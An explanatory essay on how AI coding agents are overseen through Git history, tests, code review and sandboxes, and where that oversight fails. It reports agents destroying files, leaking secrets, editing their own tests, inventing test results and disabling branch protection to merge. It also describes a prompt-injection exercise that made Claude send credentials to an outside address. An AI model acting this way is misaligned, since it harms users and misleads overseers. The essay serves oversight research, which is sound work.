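# The oversight AI agents inherit from their software environments, and what happens when they leave them

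## How can a software environment provide oversight that nobody designed for AI?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, gives running code and sending messages to other agents as examples. A tool call is a request from the model to a tool. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a tool call is a message of a fixed type that names the tool and supplies its inputs.

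The execution environment is the set of files, databases, websites, business software or machines where those calls take effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* follows the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in characterising an agent by its environment and the actions it can take there. The same model therefore poses different oversight problems in a code repository and in a payment system.

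So far agents have worked mostly among programmers' tools. Software engineering made up nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled. Programmers had spent decades filling that environment with ways to record, test and undo their own work, and an agent that works there comes under the same arrangements. An inherited oversight property is a feature of the execution environment that helps people oversee an agent although its makers built it for another purpose. There are six:

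- Visibility: people can see what the agent changed.
- Reversibility: someone can restore an earlier state after the agent acts.
- Containment: the agent's effects cannot spread beyond a set boundary.
- Checkability: people can test the result cheaply against a standard the agent did not set.
- Attribution: people can trace each change to the agent or person who made it.
- Interruptibility: a person can stop the agent mid-task and leave things in an acceptable state.

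### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop adds the delivery charge twice whenever a customer changes address at checkout. A developer describes the bug in an issue (an entry in the project's list of open work) and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub, the agent researches the code, plans a fix and makes its changes on a branch.

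A branch is a parallel line of versions in a version control system, which records changes to files so that people can return to earlier versions. Git is the most common of these systems. The agent's edits go on the branch, and the code that runs the shop doesn't change. Git's *About Version Control* gives the original reasons for version control: to revert files, compare changes over time, see who last changed something that is causing trouble, recover from mistakes and work with other developers. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a Git manual, adds accountability as a reason, since every commit (a recorded version) has a log entry.

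Next the agent runs the project's tests. GitHub gives it a throwaway development environment for this, with a firewall that limits its internet access by default. Such environments are often containers, which package a program with everything it needs and keep it apart from the rest of the machine. Programmers adopted containers mainly so that a program would behave the same way on every computer, but for the overseer the separation matters more. If the agent starts doing something foolish, the developer can stop the job and throw the environment away without affecting the shop's customers.

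The tests are small programs that other programmers wrote to catch mistakes. If one of them adds up a basket, changes the address and checks the total against the correct figure, the developer gets evidence about the fix before reading any of it. That evidence is only as independent as the test. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents may modify their own tests, and an agent that does so helps set the standard for its own work.

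Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into the shared code. The pull request shows a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Under GitHub's rules, the agent can open only a draft, and a person has to mark it as ready for review, approve it and merge it.

| Step | Tool | Original purpose | Properties it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits files | Branch | Letting several programmers work without overwriting one another | Containment, interruptibility |
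| The agent records its edits | Commit history | Recovering from mistakes and finding who changed what | Visibility, reversibility, attribution |
| The agent runs programs | Container | Giving a program the same separate set-up on every machine | Containment, interruptibility |
| The agent tries out the fix | Test suite | Catching programmers' errors before release | Checkability |
| The agent proposes the change | Pull request and diff | Letting colleagues discuss a change before accepting it | Visibility |
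| A person merges it | Branch protection and required approvals | Keeping unreviewed work out of the shared code | Containment |

The fifth row is the weak one because a diff displays every changed line, but somebody still has to read it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that people often treat line-by-line reading as the main form of human oversight. In the paper, one practitioner reports that a week's commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Another describes a backlog of pull requests because the agents wrote faster than people could review. At those volumes, the diff still shows every change but provides little oversight in practice.

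### Inherited and designed oversight

Programmers built version control, tests and code review to guard against lost files, careless edits, conflicting changes by colleagues and harmful code from strangers. Nobody planned to use these defences on AI agents, but they carry over because a wrong edit by an agent looks much like a wrong edit by a person.

Some rules for humans apply unchanged to AI agents. Many projects run automated workflows on each proposed change, and these workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. On open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, GitHub can hold back the workflows on an outsider's change until a maintainer approves them. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), the company treats its own agent like an outsider, so the workflows on the agent's changes also wait until a person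 clicks a button.

Other rules had to be changed to work with agents. Teams that require a second person's approval assume that whoever wants a change also writes it, but a developer could ask an agent to write a change and then approve it alone. GitHub therefore bars whoever requested the agent's pull request from approving it. It also names Copilot as the author of each commit and the requester as co-author, signs the commits, and links each one to a log of the agent's session. GitHub designed these controls for agents, but they would be of little use without the inherited controls they build on, such as the record of commits.

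The Model Context Protocol shows how oversight designed for agents works when it has less existing oversight to build on. Tools can carry four labels, which state whether the tool only reads, whether it destroys anything, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. The program that hosts the agent can use these labels to decide whether to skip a confirmation or display a warning, and it treats a tool without labels as potentially destructive. But the labels are only hints, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog acknowledges that whoever runs a tool can mark it as read-only and still have it delete files. For guarantees, the blog recommends network controls or sandboxing, which are much older measures that weren't designed for agents. It also reports that developers of autonomous agents already rely on sandboxing and regard confirmations as friction.

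### Is coding a special case?

Haldar (2025), in *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, argues that the success of coding agents is a poor guide to other fields. Running code shows within moments whether it works, and debuggers and test suites are already available. The people who build the models are programmers who use them all day and notice their faults. The internet also documents programming in great detail, including how teams test and release their work. In other fields, experts have never written down much of the necessary knowledge, and results take longer to appear. A marketing campaign may take months to show its effect, and the quality of legal advice may become clear only when a case ends years later.

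Haldar is explaining why these agents perform well, not why people can oversee them, but the reasons overlap heavily. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), holds that AI learns a task best when the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the model can start again, make many attempts and receive a score for each. Resetting an environment is much like reversing a change, and scoring an attempt is much like checking it. Anthropic addresses oversight directly, saying that people can test software, compare versions and review the result before release, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

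The company TinyFish argues in an essay that the safety of coding agents is not intrinsic to software. Its example is the same GitHub agent, whose work waits for approval only because the default settings require it. "Defaults are policy," the essay says, and administrators can change them. GitHub's documentation confirms that a repository administrator can switch off the security checks on the agent's code and let workflows run without approval, although GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, to count an approval by the company's AI reviewer towards the number a repository requires. Where agents manage issues instead of code, GitHub (2026) calls the approval step "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an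 agent with permission to change issues can change them directly.

Defaults also change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before most edits and commands by default. Recent versions start most interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead, unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. Another mode skips almost all permission prompts, and Anthropic tells people to use it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines.

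Users were already moving toward automatic approval before the default changed. In Anthropic's February study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That interpretation is plausible, but the newer method depends more on the environment, because someone who steps in after the fact needs a record of what happened and a way to undo it.

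Haldar and TinyFish are both right, but about different layers of the environment. Files are easy to copy exactly and programs are easy to run again, and no administrator can change that. The firewall, the held workflow and the human reviewer last only as long as somebody keeps them in place. Of the six properties, reversibility and checkability depend more on the nature of files and programs, while containment and how people use visibility depend more on settings.

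### What exact restoration requires

"Reversible" is a slippery word. In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action counts as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts. By that standard, posting a customer's address on a public page is reversible, because someone can delete the post. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ask for more. Exact restoration has three conditions:

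1. Somebody or something recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without needing another person to step in.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet only the first condition. Under the second, whether an action is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. A person who has merged the shop's bug fix can reverse the merge, but the agent cannot, because its credentials give it access only to its own branch. The deleted post fails the third condition, regardless of what the server's files now contain.

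Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples below come from their tests on Git and a small database.

| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Displaying the changes ready for the next commit | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify |
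| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes selected for the next commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Running a command that overwrites database records | Never act alone |

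In the tests, small details affected whether an action could be fully undone. Deleting a newly created table usually returned the database to its former condition, but a table with automatic numbering left an empty bookkeeping table behind, so creating a table is classed R2. The overwriting command makes its change permanent before the agent can do anything else, so a later rollback request cannot undo it. When the researchers saved the old values beforehand, a reverse update restored them. The command is therefore classed R4 without that preparation, and an operator who guarantees a saved copy may claim a lower class. The scheme allows no such reduction for disclosure. Even the R1 example, a commit, has an exception. During a merge of two branches, its documented undo lost the record of the pending merge.

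The classes are harder to apply than to define. Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, mostly by approving the AI's proposed ratings. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and another 67 were stricter, partly because of different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change. Researchers also disagree about how to classify actions that reach outsiders. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four similar classes but counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4. Their convention is safer for an overseer, because a correction does not make the recipient forget the first message.

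### The commit point

The commit point is the moment after which an effect is lasting or visible to others. This differs from a Git commit, which merely records a version and is normally easy to undo. The meaning here is closer to the one in *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents that work on shared data. CoAgent keeps what it needs to reverse an agent's actions until the agent's session commits, then deletes it: "commit means no further undo".

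TinyFish compares two agents. The first opens forty files, writes tests, fails them, rewrites its work and stops. All its changes are in an unmerged pull request, which a developer who dislikes the result can close without explanation. The second agent buys something in four steps, and the money goes to someone else's account. The coding agent acted far more independently, but its work can still be discarded. An overseer who looks only at how much freedom an agent has will worry more about the coding agent, even though the purchase is harder to undo.

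The completed payment fails the test for exact restoration. It meets the first condition, because the bank has the old balance on record. But the buyer has no authority to take the money back out of the seller's account, and the seller, an outside party, has received it and may already have shipped the goods. The remaining option is compensation, a further action, such as a refund, that offsets the payment without erasing it. Compensation depends on other people's rules. TinyFish cites American credit-card disputes, in which the card issuer must resolve a qualifying billing error within two billing cycles and at most ninety days. But if an agent ordered the wrong item within the authority its owner gave it, the charge may not be a billing error.

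A more capable model might avoid the bad purchase, but it could not undo one. Zhai and colleagues conclude more generally that such problems come from the available actions, not the planning algorithm, and that one remedy is to put the irreversible steps last. *CoAgent* does something similar with payments and external email, holding them until every agent earlier in the order has committed.

In the bug fix, the commit point is often the merge. It can come later, when merged code waits for a scheduled release and a developer can still withdraw it before it reaches customers. It can also come much earlier. In a public repository, outsiders can read the agent's work as soon as it appears, so a password that the agent copied into the code leaks before the merge. And where an administrator has switched off workflow approval, code that no person has read may run with access to the repository's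 secrets while the pull request is still awaiting review.

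## What can version control show and undo?

Until somebody merges the fix for the delivery charge, the developer can delete the agent's branch without changing the shop's code. After the merge, or if the agent damages something on the developer's own machine, recovery depends on what Git has stored.

### How Git stores a project

A commit is a snapshot of every tracked file at one moment. Git saves each distinct file content once and labels it with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from that content. The commit lists the file names with their hashes and records the previous commit (its parent), a message, a time and an author. If the agent edits two files in a project of 900, the new commit refers to two new contents and 898 old ones, so most of the snapshot takes up no extra space.

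The commit also has its own hash, which depends on everything in it, including the parent's hash. Changing an old commit changes its hash and the hash of every commit after it, so anyone with an earlier copy of the project can tell that somebody has rewritten the history.

Git keeps a branch as a name that points to its newest commit, and each new commit moves the name forward. Git produces a diff by comparing any two snapshots, so a reviewer can ask for the agent's last edit alone or for everything since the branch began. To go back, a developer has several options:

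- Restoring a file copies an old version of it out of an earlier commit.
- Reverting adds a new commit that cancels the changes in an earlier one, and both stay in the history.
- Resetting moves the branch name back to an earlier commit, so that later commits drop out of the branch's history.

Even a reset rarely destroys commits straight away. Each machine keeps a reflog, a private list of where its branches used to point, and by default Git keeps the entries for abandoned commits for about a month. Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* suggests asking the agent to search the reflog for lost code.

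Hashes also tie a review to an exact version. GitHub can cancel an approval when new commits arrive, including one from its own AI reviewer. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies twelve weeks of agent-driven development at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. In under three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed after the approval. All but one of the 84 received a new approval before the merge.

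### What Git leaves out

Willison also writes that "everything in git can always be undone". That is nearly true of committed work, but an agent can change much that never enters Git.

| What the agent changes | What Git can show | What Git can restore |
|---|---|---|
| A committed file | Every committed version | Any of those versions |
| A file with uncommitted edits | How it differs from the last commit | The last commit, without the edits |
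| A new file that nobody has added to Git | Its name, while it exists | Nothing |
| A file that Git has instructions to ignore | Nothing by default | Nothing |
| A file outside the project | Nothing | Nothing |
| A running service or its database | Nothing | Only the code and settings stored in the project |
| Data already sent to someone else | Nothing | Nothing |

Programmers often tell Git to ignore certain files to keep passwords and bulky data out of a shared history. The ignored files are therefore often the sensitive ones, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They add that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete or overwrite. A copy on a server such as GitHub survives this, but it lacks any changes made since the last upload.

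Git also records only changes to files, not when they are read. If an agent opens a file of passwords and sends it to a stranger, the Git history stays the same. Reverting code doesn't undo what the code has already done. If a faulty version of the shop's checkout runs for a day, a revert restores the old program, but that day's orders keep their wrong totals.

### Damage in practice

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 agent frameworks, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. Claude Code (97 reports)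 and OpenAI's Codex (61) appear most often.

The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no known harm. They first analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions for the labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its work and refined the definitions. The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and attacks, and each figure leaves out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

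Agents overwrote files in 44% of these cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the damage reached outside the project, to system files, the user's other files or secrets, where the project's Git history was no help. One user lost 110 legal documents when an agent copied empty iCloud placeholders, which stand in for files the computer hasn't downloaded, and then removed the originals.

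The earlier version of the paper gives the number of cases behind the figures on recovery. Zhong and colleagues could judge reversibility in 180 cases:

- In 40%, nobody could fully undo the damage. This includes 23% with permanent loss, such as personal files without a backup, and 17% with partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git.
- In 31%, recovery was trivial, often a single Git command.
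- In 29%, recovery took real effort, such as finding and restoring a backup.

These percentages cover only damage that people reported. Few people publicly complain about an error they fixed in seconds, so the 40% probably overstates how often mistakes are permanent. The study also can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. It does show that people who have Git among their tools still suffer permanent losses, often involving files that were never in Git.

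The agents often failed to report the damage accurately. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but only later in 10%. Approval prompts often failed too. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Poorly fitted sandboxes contributed to 41 reports, and some reports fall into more than one of these groups.

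Many coding tools have built-in checkpoints, which are meant to return files to an earlier point in the conversation. Zhong and colleagues compared six tools and found large gaps. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot saved changes the agent made with the tool's own editing functions, but missed those it made through shell commands, the typed instructions that run other programs. Shell commands caused 65% of the damage in the dataset. Gemini CLI and OpenCode kept a hidden Git repository instead, and Codex had no rollback. In one report, an agent deleted many files and then crashed, and the checkpoints needed to recover them were also lost.

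### Holding back every file change

The same researchers built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that stages changes to everything on the disk. The agent runs its commands inside a view of the user's files. When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the real file alone. An index links each file name to its staged version, to the original, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it, so the agent can keep working as though its changes had been made to the real files.

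After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, and YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned steps. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent cannot do. Changes therefore become final through one decision by the user instead of as each command runs. A read cannot be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens files in protected places.

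In the first test, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks. Each involved running a routine command, such as a formatter or a clean-up script, that also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. They gave the agent no hint to look for damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

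In the other three, the agent considered the changes normal. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for ordinary deployment behaviour. The deletion was still waiting for the user's decision, so the user could correct it, but only by reading the list of changes more sceptically than the agent had.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as moving or deleting a file, inside or outside the project. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS, about the same as without it. In the earlier version's results, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex with a sandbox also averaged 0.4, so staging isn't the only way to reduce prompts.

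The people who built YoloFS also designed the traps, which were tiny projects of 10 to 41 lines. The results are good evidence that an agent can use a list of effects to catch its own mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how often it would in a large project, where the list may include thousands of files. YoloFS also covers only files, so an email or a change to a remote database takes effect at once.

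### When undo erases a colleague's work

Restoring an old version of a file is safe only if nobody has made changes worth keeping since then. Suppose the shop keeps its delivery and returns policies in one text file. The agent wrongly raises the delivery charge, and a colleague later extends the returns period. The table shows how the file changes, then compares three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

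| Stage or method | Delivery charge | Returns period |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved before the agent's edit | £4 | 14 days |
| File after the agent's edit | £8 | 14 days |
| File after the colleague's edit | £8 | 30 days |
| Undo by restoring the whole file | £4 | 14 days |
| Undo only if nobody has edited the file since | £8 | 30 days |
| Undo by three-way merge | £4 | 30 days |

Restoring the whole file removes both the mistake and the colleague's work. The cautious method detects that the file has changed and leaves everything to a person. A three-way merge compares the saved copy and the current file with the agent's version. The saved copy has a different delivery charge and the current file has a different returns period. Because these differences are in separate places, the merge can accept both. If the colleague had changed the delivery charge to £6, both versions would differ from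 the agent's in the same place, and no program could determine which price the shop wants.

Waghmare and Sufi ran this kind of test on four small text files, with four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs and four where they were on the same line. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. The three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four separate-paragraph cases, and it left the four same-line cases for a person to resolve. When the system could not save a copy in advance, it blocked the agent's edit. All the edits were made one after another, so the tests don't cover a colleague typing during the restoration.

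In the later-edit cases, restoring the whole file returned exactly the bytes it had before the agent acted. A test that only compares the file with the saved copy would have counted every one of these cases as a successful recovery, even though the later edits were lost.

Git commits have the same problem. In another experiment, the agent made a commit, a colleague added another, and the researchers then used the documented undo, a reset by one commit. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. A guard that first checked which commit was newest blocked the reset, preserving the later work. Reverting the agent's commit by its hash would be the more natural remedy, since that undoes a specific commit wherever it is in the history.

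The same undo loses the record of a pending merge, which is three small markers Git uses to detect that a merge is under way. If the developer then commits again, Git creates an ordinary commit with one parent instead of a merge commit with two, and the history no longer shows that the branches were merged.

A developer could also lose the version of a file they had selected for the next commit. If they kept editing the file after selecting it, clearing the selection and adding the file again selected the newer version instead. Each of these Git results comes from two small test projects, which is enough to show that an undo can go wrong but not to estimate how often.

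### Who made the change, and who approved it?

Git copies the author's name in a commit from a settings file, so it can be anybody's. Coding tools can add a line that names the AI as co-author, but users can turn this off. Honeycomb, a software company, found that one of its heaviest Claude Code users had run 22 sessions in 30 days with no commit that credited the AI.

At Bashi AI, Manji had saved transcripts of the agents' sessions and could compare them with GitHub's records. Of 786 merged pull requests, 229 carried an explicit sign of agent involvement. Another 428 had no such sign but came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly all the pull requests. Someone who relied only on the explicit signs would have found about a third of the changes associated with agents.

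The approvals were harder to interpret. The company was preparing for a security audit, and from 3 October it required every change to its main branch to have an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding automatic updates by bots, all 263 merges in the next two weeks met the rule. In 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the code also showed signs that an agent had helped write it, but GitHub listed one person as the author and another as the approver.

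Manji doesn't conclude that people ignored those 71 changes. Some approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, and others left the decision to the agent. Nobody wrote down which were which, so there is now no way to tell from the records.

The shared account could also change the protection settings. Before 3 October, agents repeatedly switched off the approval requirement, merged particular changes, and switched it back on, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Manji proposes giving agents their own identities, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company had not yet tried this when the study ended.

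### Can reviewers keep up?

Even a perfect record of approvals would not show how carefully anyone had read the code, and reviewers now have far more of it to read. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of the code they merge. Clinton writes that once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code.

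Studies of public GitHub projects give conflicting estimates of how much human review agents' code receives. The lowest comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 pull requests by agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had only AI reviewers. By the paper's count, a person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

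But many of these projects may review very little work, whether by agents or humans. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. Their comments differed more clearly, with instructions to an AI tool making up 26% of comments on agents' work and less than 2% of those on human work.

The trend is also more encouraging than the 61% figure alone. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the roughly 14% for human-written ones.

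The same researchers warn that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests lacked an independent reviewer. The developer's review does count as oversight of the agent, because a person has checked what a machine wrote, but it doesn't serve the older purpose of having a second person check the first person's work.

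*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looks at what happens before a merge. Researchers inspected 364 merged pull requests by agents by hand and found no exchange of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. Someone may still have read and approved the code without commenting, so this figure doesn't measure how much code went unreviewed.

In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers, maintainers were stricter with agents than with people. Among pull requests without a third party's approval, 12% of those from agents were merged, compared with 61% of those from people. Nearly all of those ag  ents' pull requests came from one product, Devin.

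There is less evidence on reviewers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged several times faster. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours while weekly merges nearly tripled. Approval became compulsory and the testing system changed during the same weeks, so Manji doesn't attribute the delay to any one cause. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of reviewers' time because it includes waiting as well as reading.

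Manji also asked the company's two other engineers what they read. One usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" and had AI reviewers draft the review, then checked their findings before posting it. This engineer's reviews were useful when the engineer tested a claim against real data or repeated runs. In one, a test that had passed in the automated system failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Re-approving an unchanged diff took almost no effort and added little. The sample is small, and both engineers report to Manji, but their answers explain how review can continue at high volume while people read less of the code.

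Some companies now openly limit which code changes people review. At Anthropic, several AI reviewers examine each pull request, and people concentrate on regulated or critical code and a sample of the automated approvals. Clinton estimates that these automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. The software company Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, according to the same article. GitHub lets administrators choose which parts of a project its AI reviewer may approve. These schemes rely on someone correctly judging in advance which changes are risky enough to need human review.

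### Making code easier to review

Another approach is to change the code so that it takes less work to review. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with a small AI model as the reviewer. The model examined a Python program of about 500 lines with 11 planted flaws, each of which could do harm but passed the program's ordinary tests and automatic checks.

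Winninger prepared an ordinary version and a constrained version of the program, which behaved identically. The constrained version declared precisely what kind of data each function accepts and returns, prevented the program from altering certain data after creating it, and separated calculations from code with outside effects. It also placed the program's general rules beside the code they govern, while the ordinary version kept them in a central document. In half of the trials, the reviewer could also use a small lookup tool that showed the description and rules for any part of the program.

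| Version of the program | Flaws found without the lookup tool | Flaws found with the lookup tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Constrained | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The largest gain came from three flaws that broke a rule of the whole program. The reviewer found none of them in the ordinary version without the tool, but found all three in the constrained version, where it could examine one function at a time and still see the relevant rule. Constraints alone also led to more false alarms, with 88.9% of the reviewer's warnings correct, compared with 100% for the ordinary version. Adding the tool to the constrained version raised the share of correct warnings to 95.7%.

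The idea is plausible, but the experiment is too small to settle it. Finding one more or one fewer flaw changes the result by nine percentage points. Moving the rules next to the code may also account for much of the gain attributed to constraints in the table. The reviewer's instructions mattered as much as the code. Under an earlier set that called for a single pass, the reviewer found five of eight flaws in the ordinary version but only four of eight in the constrained version with the tool. Winninger did not test human reviewers.

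## What does a sandbox contain, and what gets out?

A reviewer sees the agent's fix for the delivery charge only after the agent has finished. By then the agent has installed software, run the shop's programs and perhaps opened files that never appear in a diff. A sandbox limits what the agent can do while it works. It is an environment where a program can reach only the files, other programs and network addresses that somebody has allowed.

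Without a sandbox, a coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs with the developer's privileges. Zhong and colleagues point out that the operating system then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. The agent can open anything the developer can, including private documents and the keys to the shop's servers.

### Kinds of isolation

The lightest method relies on access rules in the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the request. Claude Code's sandbox works this way. It lets the agent read files, but the agent can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. The same rules apply to any script or program the agent starts.

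A container gives a program its own files and its own list of running processes. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape its container. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder, but no other files on the computer.

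| | Operating-system rules | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The computer's own files, with limits on access | A separate set, plus any shared folders | A separate disk, plus any shared folders |
| Processes | Run beside the user's other programs | Cannot normally see programs outside | Run on a separate kernel |
| Network | Closed or filtered by rule | Closed or filtered by the operator | Closed or filtered by the operator |
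| Credentials | On the same computer, so a rule must block access | Absent unless somebody puts them in | Absent unless somebody puts them in |

All three methods need limits on both files and the network. According to Anthropic's October 2025 engineering article *Beyond permission prompts*, an agent with open network access could send out secret keys it finds on the disk, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system enough to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

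### Why coding suits isolation

A copy of the shop's code behaves like the original, so the agent can find the bug, break things and run the tests without touching the real shop. Only the finished change has to leave the sandbox, and it can leave through a single opening that is easy to guard.

The online version of Claude Code shows how such an opening can work. The agent's copy of Git connects to GitHub through a proxy outside the sandbox. It logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks that the agent is sending its work to the assigned branch, then attaches the real GitHub credential and passes the work on. Because the real credential never enters the sandbox, an attacker who misleads the agent cannot get it to steal that credential.

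But the copy is seldom complete. Most programs depend on software libraries from the internet, and some tests need a realistic database, so developers have to let some things into the sandbox. The agent's code can also leave it. If the developer runs the code outside the sandbox or merges it into the live shop, it gets whatever access programs have there. Isolation protects the shop while the agent works, but the tests and the reviewer still have to catch a harmful change.

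### Disposable machines and snapshots

GitHub runs the bug fix on a disposable machine, and Anthropic's chat service runs code in containers whose files last for only one session.

A developer who wants to keep the work so far can take a snapshot, which saves the state of a machine's whole disk and, on some systems, its memory. To save space, many systems copy a part of the disk only when something is about to overwrite it. Before an agent upgrades a test database, the developer can take a snapshot and return to it if the upgrade fails. This restores the database, the installed programs and even the files that Git ignores.

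Returning to a snapshot also discards every change made to the machine since. On a shared server, this could erase a colleague's work, just as restoring a whole file can. A sandbox that only the agent uses holds no such work. But Zhong and colleagues point out that an ordinary rollback erases the evidence of what went wrong, and deleting a container has the same effect. Anyone who wants to investigate later has to store the logs somewhere else.

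Running an agent on a fresh machine also may not remove an attacker's instructions, because agents increasingly keep notes, memories and shared folders between sessions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, warns that the agent will reload any instructions planted in these each time it starts.

### What isolation does for autonomy

Once a boundary is in place, the agent can work inside it without asking permission for every step. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company's 2026 article adds that users approved about 93% of the prompts they saw and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew.

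If people were approving nearly everything, removing most of the prompts may have reduced oversight only slightly. But the 84% figure measures only interruptions, so a sandbox with very loose rules would score even better. Anthropic doesn't compare how much damage agents did with and without the sandbox.

Claude Code can also reduce permission prompts by having a second model review actions. According to Anthropic, this model blocks about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because about one in six unwanted actions gets through, Anthropic treats the second model as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

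In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A rule blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer no matter who gave the instruction.

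### Why people switch sandboxes off

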